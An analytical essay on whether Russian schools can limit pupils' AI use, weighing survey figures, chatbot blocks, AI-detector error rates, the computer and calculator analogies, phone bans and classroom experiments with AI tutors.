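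Muzaev can therefore tolerate AI at home and fight it in the EGE without contradicting himself, provided that he did not mean "in any case" literally. The exam ban may well help by making cheating too risky for most candidates, but the 2026 figures do not prove this, because nobody has counted the candidates who cheated without being caught.

Much schoolwork lies between these two cases. In an ordinary classroom test, one teacher watches thirty pupils without a metal detector or a moderator, and the penalty for cheating is a bad mark instead of a lost year. The teacher can still collect phones and walk around the room, which is much more control than anyone has over homework. So Muzaev's pessimism about bans applies fully only to unsupervised work.

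Strict exams may also make his tolerance of AI at home less risky. Pupils who let a chatbot do their algebra for two years will have to sit the mathematics exam without it, and those who realise this have a reason to use AI as a helper. The incentive is strongest for older pupils in the subjects they plan to take. It is unlikely to influence a twelve-year-old doing a geography worksheet, whose EGE is five years away and may not include geography.

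## Can schools stop pupils from using AI?

No school can keep its pupils off AI altogether, since most can open a chatbot on a phone at home. But a school may still be able to keep AI out of lessons, raise the age at which children start using it alone, or make copied homework less common. Muzaev rules out all of these when he says "in any case".

### How many pupils use AI?

About four in five Russian pupils use AI, according to surveys. Kravtsov told Vesti that practically all of them do, but his only evidence was the open lesson he gave with Gref.

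Most of the Russian figures come from HSE University in Moscow, one of the country's main centres for social research. In October, *Нейросети стали частью школьной жизни* (2026), an article on the marketing news site Sostav that drew on the business daily Vedomosti, reported that 79% of pupils in grades 6 to 11 use AI. The share was 87% among the oldest pupils, and 60% of all respondents used AI at least once a week.

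Earlier press reports gave HSE's figures slightly differently. In July, Life.ru reported that 68% of sixth- and seventh-graders and 90% of senior pupils use AI, and that its use had become widespread within a single school year. In August, RT gave the 79% figure for grades 6 to 9 only. Sostav's wider range of grades is more likely to be right. If 68% of pupils in grades 6 and 7 use AI, about 90% of those in grades 8 and 9 would have to use it for the average to be 79%, the same share as among senior pupils. None of the three outlets reported how many pupils HSE surveyed or exactly what it asked, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

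The true share may be higher. HSE's researchers think some teenagers hide their use to avoid being suspected of copying, according to RuNews24.ru's *«Почти 90% старшеклассников пользуются ИИ»* (2026).

Another Russian survey produced almost the same total. The association that runs "I Am a Professional", a competition for university students, questioned 600 pupils aged 14 and 15 online between February and April 2026. Vesti reported that 78% of them used AI and that 71% used it for study. Teenagers who answer an online survey from the organisers of an academic contest may well be keener on studying and computers than their classmates.

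Maksut Shadaev, the digital development minister, said in June that about 80% of pupils regularly use AI in their studies, Vedomosti reported. That is close to HSE's figure for pupils who use AI at all, but well above its figure for weekly use.

American surveys also find that most teenagers use AI. The Pew Research Center surveyed 13- to 17-year-olds in September and October 2025. Nearly two-thirds said they had used a chatbot, about three in ten used one daily, and more than half had used one for help with schoolwork, according to eWeek's *Over Half of US Teens Use AI for Schoolwork, Pew Data Shows*. A few weeks later, Britebound, a nonprofit that helps pupils plan for life after school, surveyed 3,000 people aged 13 to 18. Education Week (2026) reports that 67% used AI for school, including 44% who also used it for personal purposes and 23% who used it only for school.

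The figure was 70% in a nationally representative survey of 1,017 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in May 2026. The research organisation NORC carried it out for Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology. These three surveys do not prove that use is rising, because the pollsters asked different questions. Pew asked about chatbots, while Common Sense Media (2026) asked about AI tools, which it defined as any website or app that simulates human intelligence to solve problems, generate content, analyse data or automate tasks. A teenager could take that to include a grammar checker.

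Children start using AI well before their teens. Common Sense Media also commissioned a survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. According to its announcement of the results, 86% use AI, with nearly a quarter using it every day. The polling firm SSRS invited the children through their parents (SSRS, *The Common Sense Media Census*, 2026), so some may have answered with a parent in the room.

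### Using AI and handing in its work

None of these totals measures how many pupils let AI do their work. The most common uses in HSE's study were getting a difficult topic explained in simple language and finding information for lessons. Muzaev would count both as using AI as a helper. The "I Am a Professional" survey put essays, problems and explanations in one category, so a pupil who asks a chatbot why the seasons change counts the same as one who has it write a report on them.

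Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* reports that 63% of teenagers who use AI said they get answers to their schoolwork from it. A quarter of AI users take the answer as it is, 31% rewrite it to sound like themselves and 35% improve it with what they know. These shares add up to more than 63% because some pupils do more than one. The quarter who copy outright are the clearest case of AI replacing a pupil's own work, but those who only change the style may learn just as little and are harder to catch. The figures don't show how often this happens, so a pupil who copied one quiz answer could be in the same group as one who copies every night.

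Pew asked teenagers about chatbot cheating at their schools, but not whether they themselves had used chatbots to write essays or other assignments, according to The New York Times' *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). Nearly 60% said that pupils at their school used chatbots to cheat "very often" or "somewhat often". Those answers partly reflect hearsay, since a whole year group can know about the same few cheats. More than a third said they had used a chatbot to edit their own writing, which only some teachers would allow.

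HSE also found that about a quarter of Russian pupils do not check the facts or the working in AI's answers, according to RT, although Sostav reports that around 80% have come across errors. Failing to check answers is not a measure of cheating either, because a pupil can leave an explanation unchecked without copying anything.

A rule against handing in work done by AI would therefore affect far fewer pupils than the 80% who use AI. If Russian teenagers behave like American ones, perhaps a quarter to a half of them sometimes submit work done mostly by AI. That is a lot of pupils, but not "practically all". That nearly everyone uses AI for something does not prove that a rule against copying is hopeless.

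### What happened when schools blocked chatbots

In the best-known ban, New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school networks and devices in January 2023, weeks after its release. Four months later the schools chancellor, David Banks, dropped the policy. He mainly argued that the city had acted out of fear and overlooked what the technology could do for pupils and teachers, although people often cite the reversal as proof that bans fail. His argument was closer to Muzaev's July statement that a ban would be wrong than to Muzaev's October claim that one is impossible. The block did not cover pupils' own phones or home computers, so it could not have shown whether a wider ban would work.

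In a more recent survey by Common Sense Media, 44% of teenagers who use AI for schoolwork had found an AI tool blocked on a school network or device, and 59% of those switched to a personal device afterwards. So about 26% of teenagers who use AI for schoolwork have got round a block this way. In its article on AI in education, the nonprofit calls this a "cat-and-mouse game" that leaves children with even less support and adult oversight.

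These numbers are stronger evidence against network filters than against rules in general. A filter covers only the school's equipment, and a pupil with a mobile phone can get past it in seconds. Still, 41% of those who met a block did not report switching to a personal device. Some may have found another AI tool that the school had not blocked, but others may have given up on using AI for that task. The survey put the question only to teenagers who use AI for schoolwork, so it left out anyone a block had stopped completely. It therefore shows that many pupils evade blocks, but not how many obey them.

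Russia has had a larger test of the same kind. OpenAI has not offered ChatGPT there, so pupils have had to use a VPN, which disguises a user's location, or go through an intermediary, and many evidently do. Sostav lists ChatGPT among the most popular services in HSE's study, alongside the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and two Russian services. A survey of parents by the financial marketplace Finuslugi found that 33% of children used ChatGPT, Govorit Moskva reported.

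But in the same survey, two Russian services ranked ahead of it, Yandex's Alisa AI at 45% and Sber's GigaChat at 36%. Parents may not know everything on their child's phone, but this is some evidence against Kravtsov's statement that pupils mostly use an American model. Many children seem to have used whichever chatbot was easiest to get, so blocking one product is unlikely to reduce total use much while others do the same job.

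### Does a ban drive use out of sight?

Russian educators who oppose a ban mostly argue that it would lead pupils to use AI in secret. Dmitry Kokarev, who heads a department for digital technology in education, writes in slides for teachers that when adults forbid a gadget, the child goes "into the shadows" and the adults lose control. He adds that a forbidden gadget gives children a reason to practise deception. Daria Saprykina, an analyst at HSE, also called a school ban on AI pointless and said it was more important to teach children to check its answers, RT reported. Muzaev therefore has some support from researchers who have studied Russian pupils.

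Half of the parents in Finuslugi's survey had noticed at least once that a child was hiding AI's help with homework. Nearly 30% of those parents tried to explain why the child should not leave the work to AI, 7% scolded the child and 17% saw no problem. Only 20% of all the parents surveyed disapproved of using AI for study, and 22% encouraged it.

These children hid their use even without a general ban, which is a problem for the argument about secrecy. A stricter rule might lead more of them to hide it. But children who hide something usually know that an adult would object, and knowing this may make them use AI less often. Secrecy does harm pupils who keep using AI anyway, because they cannot use a chatbot openly in the library or ask the teacher why its answer was wrong.

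How much harm a ban does depends on what adults would have done if pupils had used AI openly. If a teacher was not overseeing that use anyway, a ban takes away little oversight. In Common Sense Media's survey, only 27% of American teenagers said a teacher had ever talked with them about what AI is and how it works. Schools talk about rules far more, and three-quarters of the children in the SSRS survey said their school had discussed what they may and may not use AI for.

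### Limits by age and task

Governments that want limits on AI in schools have mostly stopped trying to keep it out and now set rules by age or task. China's education ministry issued such rules in May 2025, in guidelines on generative AI for primary and secondary schools. Primary pupils may not independently use tools that generate open-ended content, though teachers may use them in class. Lower secondary pupils may examine the reasoning behind AI's answers, and older pupils may use AI in research projects. The guidelines also forbid pupils from copying AI output directly into homework or exams. Russia's September 2026 recommendations closely resemble China's guidelines and also set separate rules for younger and older pupils.

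Italy's AI law of September 2025 requires children under 14 to have a parent's consent to use AI. Such a rule depends on the company knowing the child's age, and a child can enter a false date of birth.

There is little evidence yet on whether the Chinese or Italian rules have changed how children use AI. A fair test would compare similar schools with and without a limit, and survey pupils anonymously about their AI use before and after the limit began. Counting punishments would not be enough, just as counting removals from the EGE is not enough.

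During the hours of China's national university entrance exam in June 2025, Tencent, Moonshot and other Chinese firms disabled photo recognition in their chatbots so that candidates could not photograph a question and get the answer. They had to do this for only a few days, on known dates, in a country that blocks the main foreign chatbots. Russia could probably get Sber and Yandex to do the same during the EGE. It would have much less success with OpenAI, and homework has no fixed hours when companies could disable a function.

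Young children are easier to keep off AI than teenagers because adults supervise them for more of the day, fewer of them have their own phone, and they have had less time to form habits. Alexander Milkus, who heads HSE's laboratory for media communications in education, opposes a ban, but he inadvertently gave a good reason for one in the lower grades. According to Life.ru, he told a radio station that physiologists think critical thinking forms only by the age of 14 or 15. If that is right, an eleven-year-old is poorly equipped to judge a chatbot's answer without help.

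Milkus wants schools to teach the safe use of AI as persistently as they teach road safety, starting in grades 2 to 4 and repeating the lessons later. The comparison is sensible, but adults also protect children on the road with rules, such as forbidding a seven-year-old to cross a main road without an adult. The lessons Milkus proposes could likewise work alongside the ministry's limit on independent use of AI in grades 1 to 4.

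### Can AI detectors enforce a rule?

A teacher who forbids AI in homework needs some way of telling who obeyed. Many turn to AI detectors.

Some AI detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so its prose tends to be more predictable than a person's. The detector uses its own language model to measure how surprising each word is, and flags text with too few surprises. It can wrongly flag a person's work if they write plainly or use stock phrases, as schoolchildren often do.

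Other detectors are models trained to tell human writing from AI writing, using many examples of each whose origin is known. The detector then gives each new text a score. It can pick up patterns that are hard to describe, but it may do badly on text unlike its examples, such as writing by a newer chatbot or a Russian ninth-grader.

Detecting a few AI passages within human writing is harder. HSE University's *AI vs AI* describes two systems for checking scientific papers, built by a team that included HSE researcher Alexander Shirnin. AIpom looks for AI-generated insertions. It combines an encoder, which analyses a passage as a whole, with a decoder, the type of model that chatbots use to produce text. Papilusion uses only encoders and looks for passages that AI has summarised or reworded with synonyms. Both systems are meant to protect scientific publishing, so their accuracy on school essays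 could be quite different. AI text is generally harder to detect the more a person edits it.

The accuracy of AI detectors varies greatly between products. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average the detectors wrongly attributed 61% of these essays to AI, but they made few such mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The main reason was probably the non-native speakers' limited vocabulary, which makes text more predictable.

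The best detectors have improved a lot since then. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas at the University of Chicago compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one. The commercial detectors did better, and the best, Pangram, made almost no errors of either kind. This is good evidence that detection can be reliable, at least for unedited English text from that year's chatbots. But the researchers tested the detectors on texts such as reviews, news articles and CVs, while a teacher in Murmansk is checking Russian homework, perhaps with a free tool. She would need results for her own detector on Russian pupils' essays before she could trust it as much.

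Even a fairly accurate AI detector can lead to many false accusations. In an invented example, pupils hand in 1,000 essays, 300 of them written by AI. The detector catches 80% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 2% of the others. That means it flags 240 AI essays, misses 60, and wrongly flags 14 that pupils wrote themselves. About one in eighteen of the 254 flagged essays is a pupil's own work.

Now suppose that a strict rule has worked and AI wrote only 50 of the 1,000 essays. The same detector catches 40 of them but wrongly flags 19 of the 950 that pupils wrote themselves, so almost a third of the 59 flagged essays are the pupils' own work. The detector's error rates haven't changed, but a flag is much weaker evidence when fewer pupils use AI, so a school can rely less on a detector to enforce its rule as the rule becomes more effective.

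Repeated checks make a false accusation more likely. If a pupil writes 30 honest essays a year and each has an independent 2% chance of being falsely flagged, the chance of at least one false flag is about 45%. In practice the errors probably fall mostly on certain pupils, because someone whose plain style triggers one false flag is likely to trigger another. Those pupils would face a higher risk than 45%, and most of their classmates a lower one.

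Schools can't rely on teachers to check the detector's results either. In 2024 Johanna Fleckenstein and colleagues gave trainee and experienced teachers essays to judge, some by pupils and some by ChatGPT. Neither group could reliably tell them apart, and both were too confident in their judgements. The same year Peter Scarfe and colleagues submitted AI's answers to online exams at the University of Reading in England under the names of 33 invented students. The markers had not been warned, and they missed 94% of the AI answers.

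Experience with chatbots seems to help people a great deal in spotting AI-written text. In 2025 Jenna Russell and colleagues showed 300 articles to five people who often used AI for writing, and their majority verdict was wrong on only one. Few teachers have that much practice, and none can put every essay before a panel of five. But a class teacher can compare an essay with months of the same pupil's earlier work, which the people in these studies could not do. A sudden change in a pupil's writing is a good reason to ask questions, though it might also mean that the pupil enjoyed the topic more than usual.

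So schools should follow the Ministry of Education's advice not to punish anyone on a detector's score alone. They can still use the score to decide which pupils to talk to. A pupil who is wrongly flagged then faces an uncomfortable conversation instead of a failed essay.

### The case for stricter limits

The best argument for stricter limits is that a rule can reduce AI use and show pupils what is normal, even if some of them break it.

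The most prominent supporter of homework in Russia is Kravtsov, who opposes abolishing it. He argues that pupils consolidate a lesson by working on it alone. Without homework, he told interviewers in remarks reported by Zvezda, the defence ministry's television channel, pupils do not fully absorb the material and are left with gaps in their knowledge. He says pupils must understand why they have homework, and that neither AI nor an answer copied from the internet should replace their own work.

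According to Life.ru, Dmitry Soshnikov, a Russian university lecturer, thinks that having AI write texts hampers independent thinking and the ability to put ideas into words, so teenagers should keep writing essays themselves even if AI is faster. He is not calling for a general ban, and a school could follow his advice by keeping AI out of essay writing while allowing it for explanations and research.

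In Finuslugi's survey of Russian parents, 44% thought AI made children worse at thinking for themselves, and half as many objected to its use in study. A quarter thought it developed children's thinking. Some of the worried parents might welcome a school rule that saved them from arguing with their children about AI every night.

A rule could also help pupils who would rather do their own work. Common Sense Media reports that teenagers know AI can threaten their learning, yet 70% use it for schoolwork. Pew found that nearly 60% of American teenagers think cheating with chatbots is common at their school, so an honest pupil can easily feel that she is the only one still writing her own essays. A clear rule that most of the class follows makes honesty seem normal. It also gives her something to say when a friend offers to share a chatbot's answer.

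One serious objection is that a rule only some pupils obey can put those who obey it at a disadvantage. If homework counts towards the final mark and a third of the class secretly uses AI, pupils who follow the rule get lower marks, and some will soon stop following it. A school can reduce this problem, and its need to catch pupils using AI, by giving homework little or no weight in the final mark.

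The other objection is that a rule cannot set a norm unless people know what it allows. Zvezda reported that pupils may use AI for plans, drafts and checking their own work, but SecurityLab's detailed list of the uses the ministry permits does not include plans or drafts. A pupil who saw only Zvezda's report could in good faith have AI draft an essay and then find that her teacher considers it cheating. A teacher can fix this more easily than the ministry can, by writing next to each task what pupils may and may not use AI for.

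Stricter limits are therefore most likely to work for young children, for work in class and for a few clearly named tasks such as essays. Muzaev is largely right that a blanket ban on AI in teenagers' homework is pointless, because pupils can get round a block with a phone and teachers often cannot prove who wrote the text.

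## Is the comparison with computers sound?

Muzaev's comparison holds for some uses of AI but not for the one that worries teachers most, which is pupils having it do a whole assignment. Classroom computers did not ruin standards, as far as anyone can tell, but an ordinary computer could not do pupils' work for them in this way.

In RIA Novosti's paraphrase, Muzaev stated only one premise, that computers did not lower standards, although sceptics had predicted they would. He did not state the second premise, that AI resembles computers in the ways that matter for learning, or the conclusion that AI probably won't lower standards either.

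This argument from analogy rests on a single precedent, which is weak support. Fears about AI could be justified even if fears about computers were not. Standards can also hold steady while a technology does harm, if better teaching or rising incomes make up for it.

### Did computers lower standards?

Russia's results in PISA fit Muzaev's account. PISA is an international test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Between 2003 and 2018, as computers and the internet spread through Russia's schools, its average score rose from 468 to 488 in mathematics and from 442 to 479 in reading. Much else changed in those years, so computers may not have contributed to the rise. Russia has not appeared in PISA's results since 2018, so there are no PISA scores for its pupils from the years since chatbots arrived.

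For other countries, the most detailed comparison is the OECD's *Students, Computers and Learning* (2015), based on the 2012 round of PISA. It found no appreciable improvement in reading, mathematics or science in countries that had invested heavily in school technology.

Countries with more computers per student scored higher in mathematics, but this was because rich countries with good schools had bought more computers. The correlation was 0.57, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It fell to 0.35 after adjusting for national income, and became negative (−0.26) after also adjusting for mathematics scores in 2003.

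Within countries, the OECD found that students who used computers a little at school read better than those who never did, but students who used them more than average did significantly worse. These differences remained after the OECD allowed for family background.

The OECD warned that its data could not separate cause from effect, so they don't prove that heavy computer use harmed learning. A struggling school may buy computers in the hope of improving, and advanced mathematics classes may use them less than applied ones.

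Peru ran a large randomised trial of computers in schools. From 2009 its government gave small, cheap laptops to pupils in randomly chosen rural primary schools, under an international programme called One Laptop per Child. *Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2017), the first evaluation, covered 318 schools after 15 months. The programme had raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18, but it had no effect on achievement or enrolment.

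Teachers may need longer than 15 months to learn how to use a new tool. Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025), in *Laptops in the Long Run*, therefore followed a separate group of 531 schools for ten years. They found that laptops had no significant effect on academic performance, on whether pupils finished primary or secondary school, or on university enrolment. They also found some evidence that laptops lowered the share of pupils moving up a grade each year by about one percentage point.

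*The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (2026), the researchers' summary of their work, rules out an average gain of more than 0.05 standard deviations in second-grade test scores. Even a gain of that size would be very small. Some control schools also received laptops from 2011, which could have hidden an effect, but the results were the same for the earlier years, when the gap in laptop access was wider.

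Pupils did get better at using the laptops, by 0.40 standard deviations according to the 2024 version of the study, *Laptops in the Long-Run*. They did not improve on tests of reasoning, vocabulary or memory.

### What an average near zero means

The Peruvian results are evidence against the view that handing out computers would transform schools, and they offer little support for the view that it would cause a collapse. These results are averages, so the laptops could still have helped some pupils and harmed others. If half the pupils in a school gained 0.2 standard deviations and the other half lost 0.2, the average effect would be zero.

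The trial also measured the effect of providing laptops rather than using them heavily. Teachers in the laptop schools were 35 percentage points more likely to have had training, but their digital skills did not improve and computer use in class rose only a little. The laptops had no internet access, so children could not use them to look up answers or get essays written for them. By contrast, about four in five Russian pupils already use AI, mostly without waiting for their schools to provide it.

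Cueto and colleagues note that technology has raised results elsewhere in the developing world, often through structured programmes that combine extra teaching time with guided learning. How pupils use a device seems to matter more than whether they have one. This fits Muzaev's advice to use AI as a helper, but it weakens his reassurance, because we can infer little about one use of a technology from the good or neutral record of another.

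### Phones and distraction

Muzaev's account of the history looks less convincing if "computers" include pupils' smartphones. Average scores across OECD countries in the latest PISA round, held in 2025, were the lowest so far in all three subjects, according to the OECD's *Executive Summary*. Since 2015 the average has fallen by 7 points in science, 22 in mathematics and 28 in reading, as the OECD's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* reports.

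Some politicians blame technology for falling scores. Australia's education minister called for a "good digital detox", Information Age reported in *Govt blames technology as student scores hit record low* (2026). But the pandemic also closed schools during that decade, and the scores alone don't show which cause contributed most.

The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports that, on average across OECD countries, 28% of students said devices distracted their classmates in most or every science lesson. Such distraction was associated with lower science scores in 59 of the 82 education systems studied, according to Internazionale's *Teen reading slumps to worst this century due to surge in screen time* (2026).

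Scores also varied with what students used devices for. Students who spent up to five hours a day on devices for learning at school scored higher than those who spent none. Scores fell once leisure use at school passed one hour a day. These are also correlations, and pupils may reach for a phone because they are already bored or struggling in the lesson.

Muzaev's comparison is fairly sound if he means the school computer rooms of the early 2000s, but nobody can be as confident that smartphones didn't affect standards.

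### Calculators are a closer case

A calculator resembles AI more than a classroom computer does, because it does part of the pupil's work. A pupil who types in 347 × 86 gets the product without multiplying anything. Many parents and teachers feared that children who used calculators would never learn arithmetic, much as many now fear that children who use AI will never learn to write.

Researchers have tested that fear many times. In a 1986 meta-analysis, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled the results of 79 reports on calculators in schools. In most grades, pupils who used calculators alongside traditional teaching became better at pencil-and-paper mathematics than pupils who did not. The exception was grade 4, where sustained calculator use appeared to hold back the basic skills of average pupils. Children in that grade are nine or ten years old and still consolidating written arithmetic.

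Aimee Ellington pooled 54 studies in 2003 and found that pupils who had learned with calculators did better at calculation and problem-solving when they could also use them in the test. This is partly to be expected, since the calculator also helped them in the test. When calculators were not allowed in the test, the results were mixed, but Ellington found no harm to pupils' skills.

This supports Muzaev better than any of the evidence about computers. But the pupils in these studies mostly used calculators in lessons planned by a teacher, and they kept learning to calculate by hand. The studies did not test what happens when a child secretly does every sum at home on a calculator.

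Schools also kept some work calculator-free. In England, pupils may not use a calculator in the national mathematics tests at the end of primary school, nor in one of the three papers of the mathematics exam at 16. Russia is stricter and still bans calculators from the EGE mathematics exam, half a century after pocket calculators became common, though candidates may use a simple one in physics and chemistry. By contrast, the American SAT, a university entrance test, has allowed calculators throughout its mathematics section since 2024.

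Calculators became normal in schools, but their use was still restricted. Teachers decided at what age and for which tasks pupils could use them, and exam boards did not allow them where they wanted to test arithmetic. Muzaev could cite this history to argue for accepting AI, but it would also support restricting how pupils use AI.

### A tool or the whole assignment?

On an ordinary computer, a word processor corrects spelling and an online encyclopedia supplies facts, but the pupil still has to decide what to argue and write the sentences. With generative AI, a pupil can produce an answer without doing either, or even understanding the question.

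Andrei Komissarov, who advises Russia's presidential administration on AI, thinks this is the main danger. He told Govorit Moskva in September that children hand in ready-made homework and get good marks without retaining any physics or chemistry. Natalia Kopytova, who directs a Russian school, similarly told RT in November that a child who leans too heavily on AI becomes less involved in the thinking. Neither offered data in these remarks, but both identified a risk that the laptops in Peru could not have posed.

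The difference is not absolute, since Russian pupils copied finished homework long before chatbots, from books and websites of worked answers known as GDZ, short for "ready-made homework". By the mid-2010s, phone apps could solve a photographed equation. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's education director, wrote in the foreword to its 2015 study that copying prefabricated answers from a smartphone was unlikely to make students smarter.

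A GDZ book covers only the exercises in a published textbook, and a whole class that copies from it hands in the same answers. A teacher could defeat it by setting a new question, but a chatbot will answer that too, in different words for each pupil, and will explain the working to a pupil who expects the teacher to ask about it.

Defenders of the analogy can fairly reply that earlier tools also took over skills people had thought essential, and that schools adapted by teaching something else. Pupils once learned to look up logarithms in printed tables and extract square roots by hand. Hardly anyone misses these skills, and the time went to other mathematics. Perhaps schools will likewise decide that pupils no longer need to write a routine summary or a formal letter unaided. Komissarov wants schools to adapt by having pupils study theory at home and practise in class.

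This reply works where the skill is only a means to something else. Finding a logarithm was a step in solving a larger problem, and a pupil with a calculator could still solve that problem. When a chatbot writes an essay on the Time of Troubles, it takes over work such as choosing the evidence, weighing the causes and forming an argument, which the teacher wanted pupils to practise. A school that stopped teaching these skills would need to be sure that adults could do without them, and people who cannot judge an argument would struggle to check one written by a chatbot.

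Schools also have less time to adapt than they had with calculators, which spread over years as prices fell. HSE researchers found that AI use became widespread among Russian pupils within a single school year.

PISA 2025 gives an early hint that the kind of use matters with AI too. Students who used chatbots weekly "to help me learn" scored about the same in science as students who never did, after the OECD allowed for family background. Students who used them for specific tasks, such as summarising a set text or drafting an assignment, tended to score lower than those who did not. Weaker students may be more likely to hand such tasks to a chatbot, so this does not prove that AI lowered anyone's score. Still, the comparison with computers seems more convincing when a pupil asks AI for an explanation than when they ask for a draft.

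### Russia did restrict phones

Russia has also restricted mobile phones in schools, even though nearly every pupil owns one. In August 2019 Muzaev's agency, Rosobrnadzor, which Kravtsov then headed, joined the consumer and health regulator Rospotrebnadzor in advising schools to limit phone use. Sanitary rules in force since 2021 bar schools from using phones as teaching devices.

Parliament then amended the federal law on education to ban pupils from using mobile phones during lessons, except in an emergency such as a threat to somebody's life or health. Vladimir Putin signed the amendment on 19 December 2023. Pupils may still bring a phone to school, and each school sets its own rules on using it during breaks.

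There seems to be no good study of whether the Russian law has reduced phone use or improved learning. Foreign evidence suggests modest benefits at most. In 2016 Louis-Philippe Beland and Richard Murphy compared exam results at 91 English schools before and after phone bans, and found an average gain of about 0.06 standard deviations, and 0.14 among the lowest achievers. Dany Kessel and colleagues made the same comparison in Sweden in 2020 and found no effect.

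In PISA 2025, school phone bans were associated with less distraction but not with higher scores. The OECD reports that 27% of students in schools that banned phones from the premises reported frequent digital distraction in science lessons, compared with 32% in schools with neither a ban nor subject-specific guidelines on devices. After adjusting for family background, students in schools with bans scored 4 points lower in science on average. The OECD suggests that systems with weaker results may be more likely to adopt bans, so the gap is not good evidence that bans lower scores.

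Russia's school phone law already limits AI use in lessons, because a phone is the easiest way for most pupils to open a chatbot in class. A teacher who enforces the law keeps most unsupervised AI use out of the classroom without having to detect it.

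## Do pupils learn more when AI is a helper?

Pupils who use AI for hints and explanations usually learn at least as much as pupils without it, and sometimes much more. Those who let AI produce the answers hand in better work but tend to do worse when they later work without it. Experiments therefore support Muzaev's distinction between a helper and a replacement fairly well. It is much less certain that advice alone will get children to use AI as a helper, especially at home.

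### How a ready answer gets in the way

Recalling something, which psychologists call retrieval practice, makes it easier to recall later. In 2006 Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had one group of American students spend four periods reading a short passage. Another group spent one period reading it and three writing down what they remembered. Five minutes later the first group recalled 83% of the passage and the second 71%. After a week the first group recalled 40%, while the students who had tested themselves recalled 61%.

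Solving problems also teaches a pupil to recognise which method fits which question, and feedback corrects her mistakes before they become habits. Suppose she is solving 3(x − 2) = 12 and wrongly multiplies out the bracket as 3x − 2. If she shows a chatbot her working and asks where she went wrong, it can point to the bracket and she can try again. If she only asks for the answer, she gets x = 6 but doesn't find out that she multiplied out the bracket wrongly.

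Microsoft sells AI to schools, but its researchers warn in *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) that pupils can weaken their memory and higher-order thinking if they use chatbots to skip the struggle needed to acquire skills.

Pupils learn little from some kinds of effort, though, such as spending twenty minutes looking for a definition or staying stuck on the first line of a problem. A good explanation can save that time for work they learn more from.

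### The Turkish maths experiment

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran the best-known test of the two uses at a large Turkish secondary school in autumn 2023. They held four 90-minute sessions with about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11, nearly 1,000 pupils in all. PNAS published their paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, in 2025 under the title *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

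In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the pupils practised and sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely matched a practice problem. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some pupils had only their textbook and notes. Others also had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, much like ChatGPT at the time. The rest had a tutor version of the same model. Its instructions included the correct solution and common mistakes, supplied by teachers, and a rule to give hints but never the full solution.

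The table shows average marks out of 100. The mark in each of the two AI rows is that chatbot's estimated effect added to the average mark of pupils who had only their textbook and notes.

| Practised with | Practice mark | Exam mark, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor version | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice marks by 48% and the tutor version by 127%. On the exam, pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. This was a real but moderate loss, averaging 5.4 marks out of 100, or about 0.19 standard deviations.

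The tutor version avoided nearly all of that loss, but pupils who used it did only about as well in the exam as classmates with a textbook. It had more than doubled their marks on the practice sheets, so a teacher who saw only those sheets would have overestimated what the pupils could do.

Bastani and colleagues think pupils used the plain chatbot as a crutch. In their records, the most common message to it was a request for the answer. GPT-4 answered such requests correctly only 51% of the time. Its faulty reasoning lowered marks on the practice problem, but the researchers found no clear further loss on the matching exam problem. If pupils had studied and believed the bad explanations, they should have repeated those mistakes in the exam, so they had probably copied the answers without taking in the reasoning.

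Pupils who used the plain chatbot did not realise they had learned less, and those who used the tutor version overestimated how well they had done in the exam. Children who use AI badly may therefore feel no need to change how they use it.

The exam came straight after practice, so it did not measure what pupils remembered weeks later. Unlike the plain version, the tutor version withheld answers and had the right solutions to work from, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school maths than GPT-4 did in 2023, so a plain chatbot would now probably raise practice marks much further, and pupils would have even more reason to copy from it.

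### Better than what?

An AI tutor can look good or bad in a trial depending on what the pupils without AI get, which may be an excellent class, an ordinary lesson or nothing.

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), by Greg Kestin and colleagues at Harvard, compared a GPT-4 tutor with a demanding alternative, a class where students solved problems together and got feedback from experienced instructors. In autumn 2023, 194 physics students studied surface tension one week and fluid flow the next, learning one topic in the class and the other at home with the AI tutor. The median test score was 2.75 before the lessons, 3.5 after the class and 4.5 after the AI tutor, so the gain with AI was more than twice as large.

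Kestin's team designed the tutor to be a helper. They gave it the feedback notes prepared for the class and told it to make students try a problem before it revealed the answer, according to the public broadcaster KQED. The result is impressive, but it comes from two lessons at one of the world's most selective universities, and students were tested soon afterwards. It is weak evidence about what a thirteen-year-old would do with the same tutor for a year.

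The World Bank's trial in Nigeria, described in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), involved more typical pupils but an easier comparison. In June and July 2024, it offered pupils of about fifteen at nine state schools in Benin City twelve 90-minute after-school English sessions over six weeks. Pupils worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. A teacher gave them the first prompt and kept them on task. The researchers had written the prompts to make the chatbot tutor pupils instead of just giving them answers.

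Pupils who won a place in the chatbot sessions by lottery scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than those who lost. They also did 0.21 standard deviations better in the school's own English exam, which covered much more than the sessions had. But the winners had up to 18 more hours of English than the losers, with a teacher in the room, and that alone may explain some of the gain. Isolating the effect of AI would have required a third group with the same sessions but no chatbot.

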